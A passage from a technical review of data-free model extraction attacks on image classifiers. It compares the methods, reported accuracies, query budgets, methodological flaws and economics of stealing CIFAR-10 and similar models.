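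The disagreement term is computed for each image separately and the diversity term for the whole batch. If both clones confidently assign ten images to ten different classes, and agree on each image, the batch has the best possible diversity and no disagreement. A batch that one clone classifies as dogs and the other as cats has high disagreement but little diversity. Dual Student uses only disagreement, so nothing in its objective spreads the images over the classes, although its CIFAR-10 images were more evenly spread than DFME's.

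In DisGUIDE, the attacker also stores up to a million images with the victim's answers and takes three replay steps after each new batch, as in MAZE. The attacker turns an eighth of the generated images grayscale. The generator and the clones alternate, each taking one step on new images. Dual Student failed at that one-to-one ratio, and replay may make it work here.

On CIFAR-10, where the victim's accuracy was 95.54%, DisGUIDE reached 94.02% accuracy with soft labels and 20 million queries, and 87.93% with hard labels and 8 million. These are averages over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals of ±0.25 and ±1.74 points respectively, and each score is again that of two clones combined.

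DisGUIDE matched DFME's 88.10% accuracy after an average of 3.13 million queries, which Rosenthal and colleagues report as an 84% saving on DFME's 20 million. Truong and colleagues chose that 20 million budget, but DFME needs fewer queries to get close to its final accuracy, since their runs passed 85% after about 10 million. DisGUIDE still likely saves two thirds or more.

Their tests of the settings used 8 million queries and soft labels. The size of the store made little difference. Using five replay steps instead of three raised accuracy by 0.38 points but increased the running time from about 11 hours to 15. Grayscale images added 2.4 points with hard labels, but the confidence intervals overlap. None of these tests removes the disagreement term, so they don't show how much it contributes.

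Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the clones could come to agree completely on wrong answers, which would leave the generator stuck. They never saw this happen, and they suggest restarting with new random parameters if it does. An attacker could detect the problem by comparing the clones with the victim on new images.

### Images the clone is sure about

Another line of work doesn't train the generator on disagreement between the clone and the victim. In *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack* (CVPR 2022), Zhang, Li and colleagues blame the poor results of DaST and DFME on training the generator and clone against each other. They argue that an attacker can't measure disagreement with a black-box victim accurately enough to train a generator on it, so training becomes unstable and the images lose their variety. Their claim that such attacks collapse however many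 queries they use is too strong, since DFME's clones usually do well. Some of the runs by Miura and colleagues did collapse, though.

In one version of the attack, the attacker trains the generator to produce images like the victim's training data. The attacker picks random classes and trains the generator until the clone assigns each image to its chosen class, with an entropy term to balance the classes in each batch. Every epoch starts with a new, randomly initialized generator, so the attacker never has to adapt an old one to the updated clone. The clone trains on the victim's predictions, with extra weight on images where the two networks choose different classes.

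Zhang, Chen and Lyu (2022), in *IDEAL*, simplified this method for hard labels. The generator minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = \text{CE}(C(G(z)), y) + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{info}},$$

where $y$ is the randomly chosen class, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{info}}$ is the entropy term and $\lambda = 5$. It takes five steps per epoch, and then the victim labels each new image once. With 250 images per epoch, a budget of 250,000 queries lasts for 1,000 epochs.

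The objective is nearly the opposite of Dual Student's, because it favours images that the clone classifies with high confidence. The clone can still learn from such an image, because the victim may assign it to another class, and a confident mistake produces a large loss. As the clone improves, the two models will disagree less often, so the clone should learn less from each query.

Zhang and colleagues report that their extracted model reached 68.82% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using 250,000 hard labels from a 34-layer victim with 93.85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 62.68% without the entropy term, to 55.32% without a new generator in each epoch, and to 10.68%, close to guessing, without the cross-entropy term.

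The IDEAL paper also reports that its attack beats DFME by 5.83 points with 2% of the queries, reaching 63.77% after 200,000 queries against 57.94% for the paper's own run of DFME after 10 million. DFME's usual soft-label clone reaches about 85% after 10 million, and the hard-label version in the Dual Student comparison reached 68.40% after 20 million. The margin therefore shows more about the IDEAL paper's run of DFME than about the attack.

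IDEAL's count of 250,000 queries is also in doubt. Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues (2024), who proposed the later attack *CaBaGE*, found that IDEAL's public code sends the victim altered copies of each stored image but counts them as a single query. For CIFAR images, the code flips the copy at random and shifts it by up to four pixels in each direction. With 9 vertical positions, 9 horizontal positions and 2 orientations, each image has 162 possible versions. If the victim received all of them, 250,000 images would use 40.5 million queries, about twice DFME's budget. This is an upper limit, because the true number depends on how often the code draws each image.

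When Rosenthal and colleagues removed the alterations so that each image took one query, IDEAL's accuracy against a 34-layer CIFAR-10 victim was 20.40%. This is a single run by a competing group, on a newly trained victim. It may be too harsh, because an attacker could alter stored images without more queries by assuming that the victim's answer stays the same, and the corrected run doesn't do this. Even so, the extra queries in the code account for a large part of the reported efficiency, and the 68.82% should not count as a result for 250,000 queries.

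### Diversity alone

*Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) keeps only the entropy term in the generator's objective. The generator learns to make images for which the clone's predictions, averaged over a batch, are spread evenly over the classes. The clone learns to match the victim's recovered logits by minimizing the $\ell_1$ distance, as in DFME.

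They arrived at this by comparing sets of query images on one CIFAR-10 victim with 93.0% accuracy. For each set, they calculated the entropy of the victim's answers, which is at most 2.30 for ten classes.

| Images sent to the victim | Entropy of the answers | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 1.05 | 18.4% |
| SVHN | 1.10 | 36.9% |
| Random noise | 1.20 | 32.8% |
| Label-diversity generator | 1.95 | 88.5% |
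| CIFAR-100 | 2.16 | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.30 | 92.5% |

Accuracy mostly rises with entropy, though the order is partly reversed among the three low-entropy sets. Photographs of faces do worse than noise, so realistic images are not enough. But the table has only six rows, and the high-entropy sets also differ from the others in many ways.

With 20 million queries, the label-diversity attack reached 88.5%, compared with 86.9% for the group's own run of DFME. A generator that receives no information about where the clone is wrong did at least as well as one that spends queries to find out. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that diversity is not the whole explanation, because DFME's images have fairly low entropy and still produce a good clone. They suggest that harder images can make up for less variety.

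One of their variants computes the entropy for each image separately and then averages, which rewards images that the clone is unsure how to classify, whether or not the batch covers all the classes. It also gave good clones, though the original loss gave the best ones. An attack can therefore succeed by finding ambiguous images, and class balance may matter less than the title suggests.

Their result also seems to conflict with IDEAL's, where the clone learned almost nothing when only the entropy term remained. But the two experiments differ in almost everything else. IDEAL had hard labels and nominally 250,000 queries, and it replaced the generator in every epoch, while the label-diversity attack kept one generator for 20 million soft labels. IDEAL's failure may also be explained by the fact that a batch maximizes the entropy term if the clone gives every image 10% for every class, and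 hard labels for such images may be nearly all the same.

The label-diversity attack helps explain why the $\ell_1$ distance did so well in DFME. The attack's generator never uses the clone's loss, so changing that loss directly affects only the clone's training steps. Replacing the $\ell_1$ distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence lowered the clone's accuracy from 88.5% to 75.8%, a drop of 12.7 points, similar to the 11.4-point drop in DFME. Much of the drop in DFME therefore probably came from the clone's training too.

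### Selecting images before sending them

CaBaGE keeps DisGUIDE's two clones and its use of disagreement and diversity, and adds three components. Eight generators each produce an eighth of every batch, so a failure in one doesn't spoil all the images. In each round they make 1,000 images, but the attacker sends only 250 to the victim. These include equal numbers from each class the clones predict, with preference for images on which the clones disagree most. The attacker also divides the store of old answers equally among the classes and tends to keep images that are hard for the clones.

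Choosing images this way requires no queries because the attacker ranks them using the clones. In DFME, the attacker must query the victim with an image to learn how much the victim's output differs from the clone's.

On CIFAR-10, with the same budgets as DisGUIDE, CaBaGE reached 94.36% with soft labels and 89.28% with hard labels, which is 0.34 and 1.35 points higher. With hard labels, it also learned the number of classes during the attack. Rosenthal and colleagues call this setting new, but Dual Student had already covered it.

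The soft-label clones gave the same answer as the victim on 97.32% of the test images and copied most of its errors. The victim misclassifies 4.46% of the images and the clones 5.64%, but they disagree on only 2.68%. At least 3.7% of the images must therefore be misclassified by both, which is about five sixths of the victim's errors.

CaBaGE's components contribute unevenly. Against a 34-layer CIFAR-10 victim with 250,000 hard labels, DisGUIDE with as many replay steps as CaBaGE reached 22.04% on average over nine runs. The balanced store raised this to 28.78%, eight generators left it nearly unchanged at 28.25%, and selecting the images lowered it to 26.34%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Selection may help on other datasets, but it showed no benefit in these CIFAR-10 runs.

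### The reported results side by side

The accuracies below come from each attack's own paper, using the published version for MAZE. The victim network has 16 layers in DaST, 20 in MAZE and 34 in all the others. The DaST paper doesn't give its victim's accuracy.

| Attack | Victim's gradient | Answers | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Clone's accuracy | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | estimated | soft | 30 million | 92.26% | 89.85% | 0.97 |
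| DFME | estimated | soft | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% | 0.92 |
| DaST | not used | soft | not stated | not stated | 25.15% | unknown |
| DaST | not used | hard | not stated | not stated | 20.35% | unknown |
| Dual Student | not used | soft | 20 million | 95.5% | 91.34% | 0.96 |
| Dual Student | not used | hard | 20 million | 95.5% | 78.72% | 0.82 |
| DisGUIDE | not used | soft | 20 million | 95.54% | 94.02% | 0.98 |
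| DisGUIDE | not used | hard | 8 million | 95.54% | 87.93% | 0.92 |
| IDEAL | not used | hard | 250,000 (disputed) | 93.85% | 68.82% | 0.73 |
| Label diversity | not used | soft | 20 million | 93.0% | 88.5% | 0.95 |
| CaBaGE | not used | soft | 20 million | 95.54% | 94.36% | 0.99 |
| CaBaGE | not used | hard | 8 million | 95.54% | 89.28% | 0.93 |
| CaBaGE | not used | hard | 250,000 | 93.85% | 26.03% | 0.28 |

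Dual Student, DisGUIDE and CaBaGE score two clones combined, and the other attacks score one.

### How much comes from dropping the gradient

An attacker doesn't need the victim's gradient to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. Four attacks with different objectives have reached at least 88% without it. It is harder to tell whether estimating the gradient is a mistake, because no attack in the table differs from DFME only in whether it estimates the gradient.

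Dual Student comes closest to a controlled comparison with DFME. It kept DFME's generator, architectures and ratio of steps, and gained 3.2 points of accuracy. That gain combines the effects of 40% more rounds for the same query budget, a different generator objective and averaging two clones. A run of DFME with two averaged clones would separate the effect of averaging from the other two, but the paper doesn't report one.

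DisGUIDE's lead over Dual Student, 2.7 points, is nearly as large, and neither attack uses the victim's gradient, so the lead must come from replay, the diversity term, the learning rates or other details. MAZE also suggests that replay matters, since with replay it does well even though it uses most of its queries to estimate the gradient. An attack with replay, a diversity term and an estimated gradient might come close to DisGUIDE, but none of these papers tests one.

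MEGEX, which gets the exact gradient from the victim's explanations, reached 92.3% with one clone and no replay. Dual Student reached 91.3% with the same budget, which suggests that two clones recover most of what the exact gradient would provide. DisGUIDE and CaBaGE do better than MEGEX without any gradient from the victim, so by that stage a more accurate gradient is no longer the main thing the attacker lacks.

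Skipping gradient estimation saves only some of the queries, because the clones still have to learn from millions of the victim's answers. With 250,000 hard labels, CaBaGE's clone of the 34-layer CIFAR-10 victim classified 26% of the test images correctly, and DisGUIDE's clone 18%.

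## Attacks that start from public images or a pretrained generator

In DFME and MAZE, the generator starts with random weights, so the attacker uses up queries on early images that are close to noise. Photographs and some pretrained image generators are free to download, and an attacker can use them to build knowledge about images, called an image prior, into the queries. This should reduce the number of queries needed.

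### A hundred of the victim's training images

Kariyappa and colleagues extended MAZE to an attacker who holds 100 random images from the victim's training set, about 0.2% of it. They call this version MAZE-PD, for partial data. It adds a network called the critic, which gives every image a score. The attacker trains the critic to score the 100 real images high and the generated ones low, and the largest gap it can reach estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two kinds of image:

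$$W = \max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))]$$

This distance measures how far the generated images would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of the real ones. The formula holds only if the score never changes by more than the distance between two images, so a penalty keeps the critic's gradient close to length 1. The generator then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\text{KL}\big(V(G(z))\,\|\,C(G(z))\big) - \lambda D(G(z)),$$

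with $\lambda = 10$. The first term is MAZE's disagreement loss, and the second rewards images that the critic takes for real. The critic's ten training steps per round use no queries.

The table gives the queries each attack needed for a normalized accuracy of 0.90, from the first version of the MAZE paper.

| Victim | MAZE | MAZE-PD | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | over 30 million | 2.5 million | over 12 times |
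| SVHN | 1.25 million | 0.675 million | 2 times |
| GTSRB | 30 million | 1.25 million | 24 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 10 million | 3 times |

These reductions are rough because Kariyappa and colleagues tried only seven query budgets between 0.625 and 30 million. On CIFAR-10, MAZE presumably fell short at 20 million queries and MAZE-PD at 5 million, so the true reduction could be anywhere from two to six times. The FashionMNIST row also conflicts with the same version's main result, in which MAZE reached 0.91 with 30 million queries. The published version reports 0.90 with 5 million, which would make the reduction about two times instead of 12.

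MAZE-PD's best clones reached normalized accuracies of 0.97 to 1.0 on all four victims. JBDA, which starts from 100 images of the same kind, stayed below 0.30 on three of them, so how the attacker uses the images matters as much as having them. MAZE-PD's generated images began to look like garments, traffic signs and cars, with objects distinct from their backgrounds.

A hundred real images also serve as a small test set, which an attacker without data lacks. But they come from the collection the owner keeps private, and Kariyappa and colleagues don't call this attack data-free.

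### Unrelated photographs and drawn shapes

Images unrelated to the victim's task are much easier to get. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) describes DFMS-HL, an attack that uses such images and needs only hard labels from the victim. The attacker first trains an ordinary GAN on the unrelated images, without querying the victim. The victim then labels 50,000 images, some from the GAN and some from the original collection, and the attacker trains a first clone on these labels.

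This clone helps to retrain the generator, whose loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{div}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}.$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the usual GAN loss, which keeps the images close to the starting collection. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$ is the class-diversity term that DisGUIDE later borrowed, computed on the clone's outputs. The loss has no term that rewards disagreement between clone and victim.

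The attacker then trains a new clone from scratch on another 50,000 answers. Next, the attacker alternates between one generator step and one clone step for 8 million more queries, for a total of 8.1 million on CIFAR-10.

Sanyal and colleagues tried several image collections as starting points. One contained 40 CIFAR-100 classes with no counterpart in CIFAR-10, such as furniture, flowers and trees, and another contained ten of those 40. For a run without photographs, they used a short program to draw 50,000 pictures of overlapping triangles, rectangles, circles and ellipses on a plain background, then blur and shrink them. A soft-label version of the attack, DFMS-SL, uses the $\ell_1$ distance and the logit recovery from DFME, with 20 million queries. The victim was a 34-layer network with 95.59% accuracy, and the clone had 18 layers.

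| Starting images | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 40 unrelated classes | 92.06% | 93.96% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 of those classes | 85.53% | 90.88% |
| CelebA (faces) | 85.82% | not reported |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 84.83% | not reported |
| Drawn shapes | 84.51% | 91.24% |

(The paper is inconsistent about whether the victim had 18 or 34 layers in the SVHN run, and the same doubt applies to CelebA.)

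With hard labels, four of the five collections end within 1.3 points of each other. Drawn shapes do about as well as photographs of faces, so the subject of the pictures seems to matter very little. The fifth collection, the set of 40 classes, stands out. It has four times as many images as the set of ten and comes from the same larger collection as CIFAR-10, so these "unrelated" classes differ from CIFAR-10 more in subject than in look.

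The attack also gets a far more accurate clone from these images than an attacker would by sending them directly to the victim. Liu and colleagues got a clone with 18.4% accuracy by sending faces, and Truong and colleagues got one with 66.6% by sending house numbers. The comparison is uneven because DFMS-HL had many more queries, but those queries came from a generator that could move away from its starting point.

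Sanyal and colleagues also tested the parts of the attack separately against a weaker victim, an AlexNet with about 80% accuracy. Without discriminator training, the clone's accuracy fell from 67.03% to 57.06% and the images degenerated. Removing the diversity term lowered accuracy by about six points. Size mattered most in the choice of shapes. Against an 18-layer victim, the clone reached 80.34% accuracy with large shapes alone, 56.30% with small shapes alone, and 85.92% with an equal mix.

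The shapes contain no information about dogs or trucks, so everything the clone learned about them came from the victim's answers. The shapes do supply a rough idea of how images are put together, which seems to help most when queries are few. Against the AlexNet, 50,000 queries that began with grey shapes gave a first clone with 44.57% accuracy. With a full budget, the advantage disappears. DisGUIDE, which starts from random weights, reached 87.93% with 8 million hard labels, 3.4 points more than DFMS-HL did from shapes, although DisGUIDE's score combines two clones. With soft labels, the label-diversity attack, which also uses no starting images, matched the 0.95 normalized accuracy of DFMS-SL with shapes.

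Attacking with photographs from the 40 classes still gives better results when only hard labels are available. It reaches 92.06%, which is 2.8 points above CaBaGE, the best attack without images at that budget.

Changing the loss from the $\ell_1$ distance to the KL divergence lowered DFMS-SL's accuracy from 91.24% to 88.40%, a much smaller drop than the 11 to 13 points in DFME and the label-diversity attack. The harm from the KL divergence therefore depends on the rest of the attack, perhaps on how natural the queries look.

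The starting images matter more on CIFAR-100. With 10 million hard labels from a victim with 78.52% accuracy, DFMS-HL reached 72.83% accuracy when it started from CIFAR-10 photographs and 43.56% when it started from shapes.

### Asking a diffusion model for each class

A diffusion model makes images by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Stable Diffusion, the one these attacks use, learned from captioned web images to produce a picture that matches a written description. An attacker who knows the names of the victim's classes can prompt it for pictures of those classes.

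Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, generated 200,000 pictures per dataset from prompts of the form "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and shrank them to the size the victim expects. The clone first trains on these pictures with the class in the prompt as the label, which takes no queries. The attacker then picks an equal number of pictures from each class, sends each picture to the victim once, and continues training the clone on the hard labels that come back.

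The paper's results table gives the clone 81.51% accuracy after 5,000 queries against a 34-layer CIFAR-10 victim (93.92% accuracy). Elsewhere the text gives 87% for the same budget but 84.22% for 10,000 queries, so 81.51% is the credible figure. DFME, DisGUIDE and the other attacks that train a generator from scratch stayed between 10% and 13%. This is unsurprising because DFME, for example, uses 1,792 queries per round with its published settings, so 5,000 queries cover fewer than three rounds.

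Before the second stage, the paper's clone classified 80.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly without a single query to the victim. The victim's answers to 5,000 queries therefore added about one percentage point, and 200,000 answers added about seven, bringing the clone to 87.86%. Anyone with Stable Diffusion can make the 80.6% classifier without taking anything from the victim.

Even with the paper's smallest budget of 30 queries, or three per class, the clone reached 73.64% accuracy on ImageSquawk, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A network can hardly learn ten classes from 30 hard labels, so almost all of that accuracy must come from the first stage.

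Querying the victim helped more on CIFAR-100. The clone's accuracy rose from 45.5% without queries to 60.51% after 150,000, compared with 79.89% for the victim. Skipping the first stage and training only on the victim's outputs gave 43.4%.

The E³ attack, from *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024), also uses a pretrained model and the names of the classes. It selects queries by passing the class names to the text encoder of MobileCLIP, a small network that relates pictures to words. To save computation, the clone trains first on images of 24 by 24 pixels, then on the full 32 by 32. The attacker also softens the answers with a temperature of 100, or 1,000 in the setting without data. At 1,000, the logits 4, 2 and 0 from the earlier example become probabilities of 33.40%, 33.33% and 33.27%. Matching these probabilities amounts to matching the logits after subtracting their mean,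 much as DFME does.

The abstract claims a gain of over 50 percentage points on CIFAR-10 against generator-based attacks, with 0.5% of their queries and less than a fifth of their running time. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the attack in that comparison must have scored below 50%. DFME reaches 88% with 20 million soft labels, so the claim must concern much harsher conditions and is little evidence of which approach is better when queries are plentiful.

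### Searching inside the diffusion model

Prompting a diffusion model with class names gives the clone typical frogs and trucks to train on, but less typical images may reveal more about a particular victim. *DiMEx*, a January 2026 preprint by Thesia and Suthar, therefore uses the victim's answers to steer the diffusion model.

Stable Diffusion works on a compressed form of the image, the latent, which has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. This is too many to search with a few thousand queries. DiMEx searches a much shorter list $\theta$ instead and turns it into a latent with a fixed random matrix, $z = A\theta$. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of untried points and how uncertain each prediction is, chooses the next $\theta$. The attacker adds small random changes to the resulting latent to get a cloud of similar ones, and the diffusion model turns them into images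 for the victim to label. The search looks for latents that maximize the entropy of the victim's answer,

$$-\sum_i V_i \log V_i,$$

because a victim that spreads its probability over several classes is probably near a decision boundary. After the last query, the clone trains on all the pairs.

The victim models had 34 layers and were initialized with ImageNet weights. Thesia and Suthar measured how often the clone and the victim make the same prediction. The table gives their hard-label results, with DiMEx before DFME in each cell.

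| Victim's data | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 52.1% / 35.6% | 81.5% / 75.2% | 92.4% / 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.5% / 25.1% | 68.9% / 62.3% | 83.1% / 85.2% |
| GTSRB | 55.4% / 38.2% | 86.3% / 82.1% | 96.1% / 97.2% |
| STL-10 | 45.2% / 12.4% | 71.4% / 35.6% | 80.8% / 79.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.0% / 5.0% | 45.0% / 18.0% | 59.4% / 40.0% |

DiMEx leads on all five datasets at 2,000 and 10,000 queries, but by 100,000 queries DFME has overtaken it on three of them. Thesia and Suthar call the early stage the "cold start" and conclude that a pretrained generator removes it.

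The hard-label numbers are doubtful because they can't come from the objective as written. A hard label gives one class a probability of 1 and the rest 0, so its entropy is zero for every image and can't guide the search. The paper doesn't explain what objective was used instead.

The DFME column in DiMEx's table is also far out of line with other work. In it, DFME agrees with a CIFAR-10 victim on 85.2% of images after 100,000 hard labels. In the comparison by Beetham and colleagues, DFME reached 68.40% accuracy after 20 million, two hundred times as many. Shi and colleagues measured 10.51% after 5,000 queries, while DiMEx's table has 25.1% after 2,000. Victims that start from ImageNet weights may be easier to copy, as Atli and colleagues found with surrogate images, but the effect would have to be very large to explain these differences.

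The zero-query clone of Shi and colleagues is a stronger baseline for DiMEx. On the CIFAR-10 test images, the clone was 80.6% accurate and its victim 93.9%, so the two must agree on at least 74.5% of the images. DiMEx reached 68.9% agreement after 10,000 queries. The victims differ, but prompting Stable Diffusion with the class names seems to work better than DiMEx's 10,000 steered queries. Thesia and Suthar did not test a clone that learned only from the diffusion model.

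### Whether a diffusion model counts as data

Most authors who use pretrained generators call their attacks data-free. Thesia and Suthar assume that the attacker has neither the victim's training set nor surrogate images from the same distribution, and they don't count the diffusion model as either. Wang and Luan's survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), likewise uses "data-free" to mean that the attacker lacks in-distribution data, and it lists attacks with diffusion models under that heading. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025), by Ye, Zhu and colleagues, applies the term to attacks built on generative AI.

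The older usage of "data-free" was stricter. Kariyappa and colleagues required that the attacker have neither the training set nor "a good way to sample from the target data distribution". For a classifier of frogs, ships and trucks, a network that generates images of those classes on request is a good way to sample, so an attack that uses one would not be data-free under this definition. Sanyal and colleagues fall between the two positions. In one table they mark every attack that uses unrelated photographs, including KnockoffNets, as data-free, but in another they list KnockoffNets among the attacks that need data. They report their own results as "data-free" only for the drawn shapes.

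The stricter usage fits the argument for these attacks better. Data-free extraction is supposed to threaten owners whose images exist nowhere else, but a diffusion model helps only to the extent that similar images were on the web when it was trained. It may also store some of those images nearly intact. *SIDE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracted training images from diffusion models, including ones that take no prompt, in experiments on CIFAR-10, CelebA, ImageNet and the web collection LAION-5B. This doesn't show that Stable Diffusion can reproduce the CIFAR-10 test set, but it makes a diffusion model look more like a compressed image collection, so querying with its output is close to querying with surrogate data.

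Whether such an attack counts as data-free matters less than how much of its result comes from the prior, which an experiment can measure. The simplest control is a clone trained on the prior alone. Shi and colleagues ran this control, and on CIFAR-10 it accounts for nearly all of their result at 5,000 queries. Any attack that builds on a pretrained generator needs this baseline, and a comparison with DFME at a query budget where DFME can't work doesn't replace it.

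A stronger test would use a victim whose classes the prior has no information about, such as photographs sorted by a private rule or defects graded with one production line's internal codes. A clone built from the prior alone would then do no better than chance, so any accuracy above chance would come from the victim. Another check is whether a clone repeats the victim's peculiar mistakes, which it can learn only from the victim's answers, as CaBaGE's clones did. Shi and colleagues report only accuracy, and Thesia and Suthar's agreement figures combine shared errors with shared correct answers.

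None of the attacks in this section was tested on a victim whose training images have no public substitute. Thesia and Suthar motivate DiMEx by saying that medical and industrial images are of this kind, but they tested it on house numbers, everyday objects and animals. The only dataset they describe as industrial is GTSRB, which contains photographs of traffic signs, and those are easy to find on the web.

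## Whether the queries cost less than the data they replace

Copying a classifier pays only if it costs less than building one, which takes images, labels, computing time and some skill. A data-free attacker needs neither images nor labels, but may have to pay for millions of queries. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) compared these costs and found that attackers often don't make the savings that the literature on these attacks takes for granted.

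### The price of labels and the price of queries

Shafran and colleagues call collecting images "practically free", which leaves labelling as the main cost of the data. Paying people to label CIFAR-10's 60,000 images would cost about $2,000 through Google and $2,400 through Amazon ($0.04 per image).

DFME uses 20 million queries on CIFAR-10. For these to cost less than Amazon's labels, each must cost less than $2,400 / 20,000,000 = $0.00012, or 12 cents per 1,000 queries. (The sentence in the paper that gives this threshold names Google, but the number comes from Amazon's price. Google's $2,000 would give 10 cents per 1,000.)

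Published query prices are mostly higher. In *Can't Steal?*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) used $1 per 1,000 queries, from the price list of Rekognition, Amazon's ready-made image recognition service. In their DisGUIDE paper, Rosenthal and colleagues estimate that 20 million queries would cost up to $100,000, which they say would defeat the purpose of stealing the model. They cite prices that Tramèr and colleagues collected in 2016, and their estimate matches the highest of these, BigML's $5 per 1,000 queries.

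| Price per 1,000 queries | Where the price comes from | Cost of 20 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | BigML, lowest price in 2016 | $2,000 |
| $0.12 | break-even with Amazon's labels | $2,400 |
| $0.50 | Google, lowest price in 2016 | $10,000 |
| $1 | Amazon Rekognition, as quoted in 2022 | $20,000 |
| $5 | BigML, highest price in 2016 | $100,000 |

Only BigML's lowest price is below the threshold. These prices are several years old, and services may charge less now, especially to large customers. But Rekognition's price would have to fall by 88% before 20 million queries cost as little as the labels. Later attacks need fewer queries, which lowers the total cost more than any likely discount would. DisGUIDE matched DFME's accuracy after 3.13 million queries on average, which would cost $3,130 at $1 per 1,000, still more than the labels but not by much.

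The result also depends on how much the labels cost. Shafran and colleagues mention a far higher price, $0.80 per label for a set of 3,000 images. At that price, all 60,000 labels would cost $48,000, while 20 million queries at $1 per 1,000 would cost $20,000, so the queries would be cheaper even if the images were free. The sceptics' calculation is therefore right for pictures of frogs and trucks, which anyone can label in a second or two, but not for every kind of image.

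### How much the attacker's own data matters

Shafran and colleagues also found that having more images like those the victim was trained on helps an attacker much more than choosing queries cleverly.

These experiments used DFME itself, with the usual 20 million queries, and also gave the attacker up to 30% of the victim's data. The paper plots DFME's accuracies but doesn't list the numbers. The baseline accuracies it reports are 79.21% with 10% of the data and 92.09% with 50%.

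The published DFME clone reached 88.1%, which lies between these two baselines. If the percentages refer to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 20 million queries did about as much for the clone as 5,000 to 25,000 labelled photographs. At $0.04 each, those labels cost $200 to $1,000. By this calculation, the queries would cost the same as the labels at 1 to 5 cents per 1,000, so the threshold of 12 cents favours the attack. The range is approximate because the two papers use different networks and training recipes.

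In another experiment, Shafran and colleagues altered the victim to give misleading answers on out-of-distribution inputs and its usual answers on images like its training data. An attacker with suitable photographs can still learn from the answers, but one who queries the victim with invented patterns trains the clone on wrong answers. They ran DFME, among other attacks, against this victim too. The change made the victim less accurate for honest users, presumably because it misclassifies some of their images as out-of-distribution.

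The altered victim helps show where an attack gets its information, but ordinary classifiers don't behave this way. Their answers on meaningless patterns reveal something about how they sort real images, as Micaelli and Storkey found with their student models, and DFME depends on this. The experiment doesn't show that DFME fails against ordinary victims, and in published results it usually doesn't fail. The experiments do support the conclusion that a modest number of the right images can replace a great many queries.

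An attacker who already has the right images can use the victim as a cheap labeller, the "labelling oracle" of the paper's title. At $1 per 1,000 queries, labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost $60, compared with $2,400 for Amazon's human labellers. The $2,340 saved is nearly all the attacker can gain, since the images and the training have to be paid for either way.

### When images are expensive to collect

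The sceptics' cost comparison changes if images cost money. CIFAR-10 favours their argument because its photographs came from the web. Shafran and colleagues themselves name medical data as an exception.

A short calculation shows how expensive the images would have to be. Suppose that building the classifier takes $N$ images, each of which costs $c$ to collect and $\ell$ to label, and that the attack takes $Q$ queries at a price of $p$ each. The two routes cost the same when $N(c + \ell) = Qp$, so the break-even collection cost is

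$$c = \frac{Qp}{N} - \ell.$$

For a dataset of 60,000 images with labels at $0.04 each, an attack that uses 20 million queries at $1 per 1,000 costs $20,000, or about $0.33 per image. The attack is cheaper than building the dataset if each image costs more than about $0.29 to collect, not counting its label. At $5 per 1,000 queries, this threshold rises to about $1.63.

The table repeats the calculation for 25,000 images, because half of the training set was enough to train a better classifier than DFME's clone. It also covers the 3.13 million queries that DisGUIDE needed to match DFME. All the figures are calculated, using a price of $0.04 per label.

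| Queries | Images they replace | Break-even cost per image at $1 per 1,000 queries | Break-even cost per image at $5 per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million (DFME) | 60,000 | $0.29 | $1.63 |
| 20 million (DFME) | 25,000 | $0.76 | $3.96 |
| 3.13 million (DisGUIDE) | 60,000 | $0.01 | $0.22 |
| 3.13 million (DisGUIDE) | 25,000 | $0.09 | $0.59 |

At a wage of $20 an hour, $0.29 pays for 52 seconds of work and $1.63 for about five minutes. Downloading a picture takes far less time than either. Photographing a retina takes a patient, a special camera and a trained person's time, and probably costs more than any figure in the table. A photograph of a defect on a production line may cost the factory almost nothing, because it already has a camera there, but an outsider can't get one at any reasonable price.

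Truong and colleagues' argument about rare data therefore makes economic sense, and DisGUIDE's lower query count strengthens it. But the calculation depends on the attack needing no more queries for retinal photographs than for CIFAR-10, and no experiment in these papers supports that assumption.

Specialized classifiers may also need fewer images, which favours building over stealing because the query cost is spread over a smaller dataset. With 3,000 training images at $0.80 per label and 20 million queries at $1 per 1,000, the break-even collection cost rises to $5.87 per image.

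### Cheap theft with public photographs

Stealing a classifier can still be cheap if the attacker uses public photographs as queries. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* raises doubts similar to those of Shafran and colleagues, arguing that researchers have exaggerated how cost-effective model extraction is. In particular, data-free attacks need long training, and their more elaborate algorithms often require more expertise than training a classifier from scratch. The paper's attack, E³, uses the class names to select its queries from ImageNet.

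With 100,000 of these photographs, E³ reached 94.37% accuracy against an 18-layer CIFAR-10 victim that scored 94.97%. At $1 per 1,000 queries, the queries would cost $100, compared with $2,400 for Amazon's labels. An attacker with access to ImageNet would therefore save only $2,300 by stealing this model.

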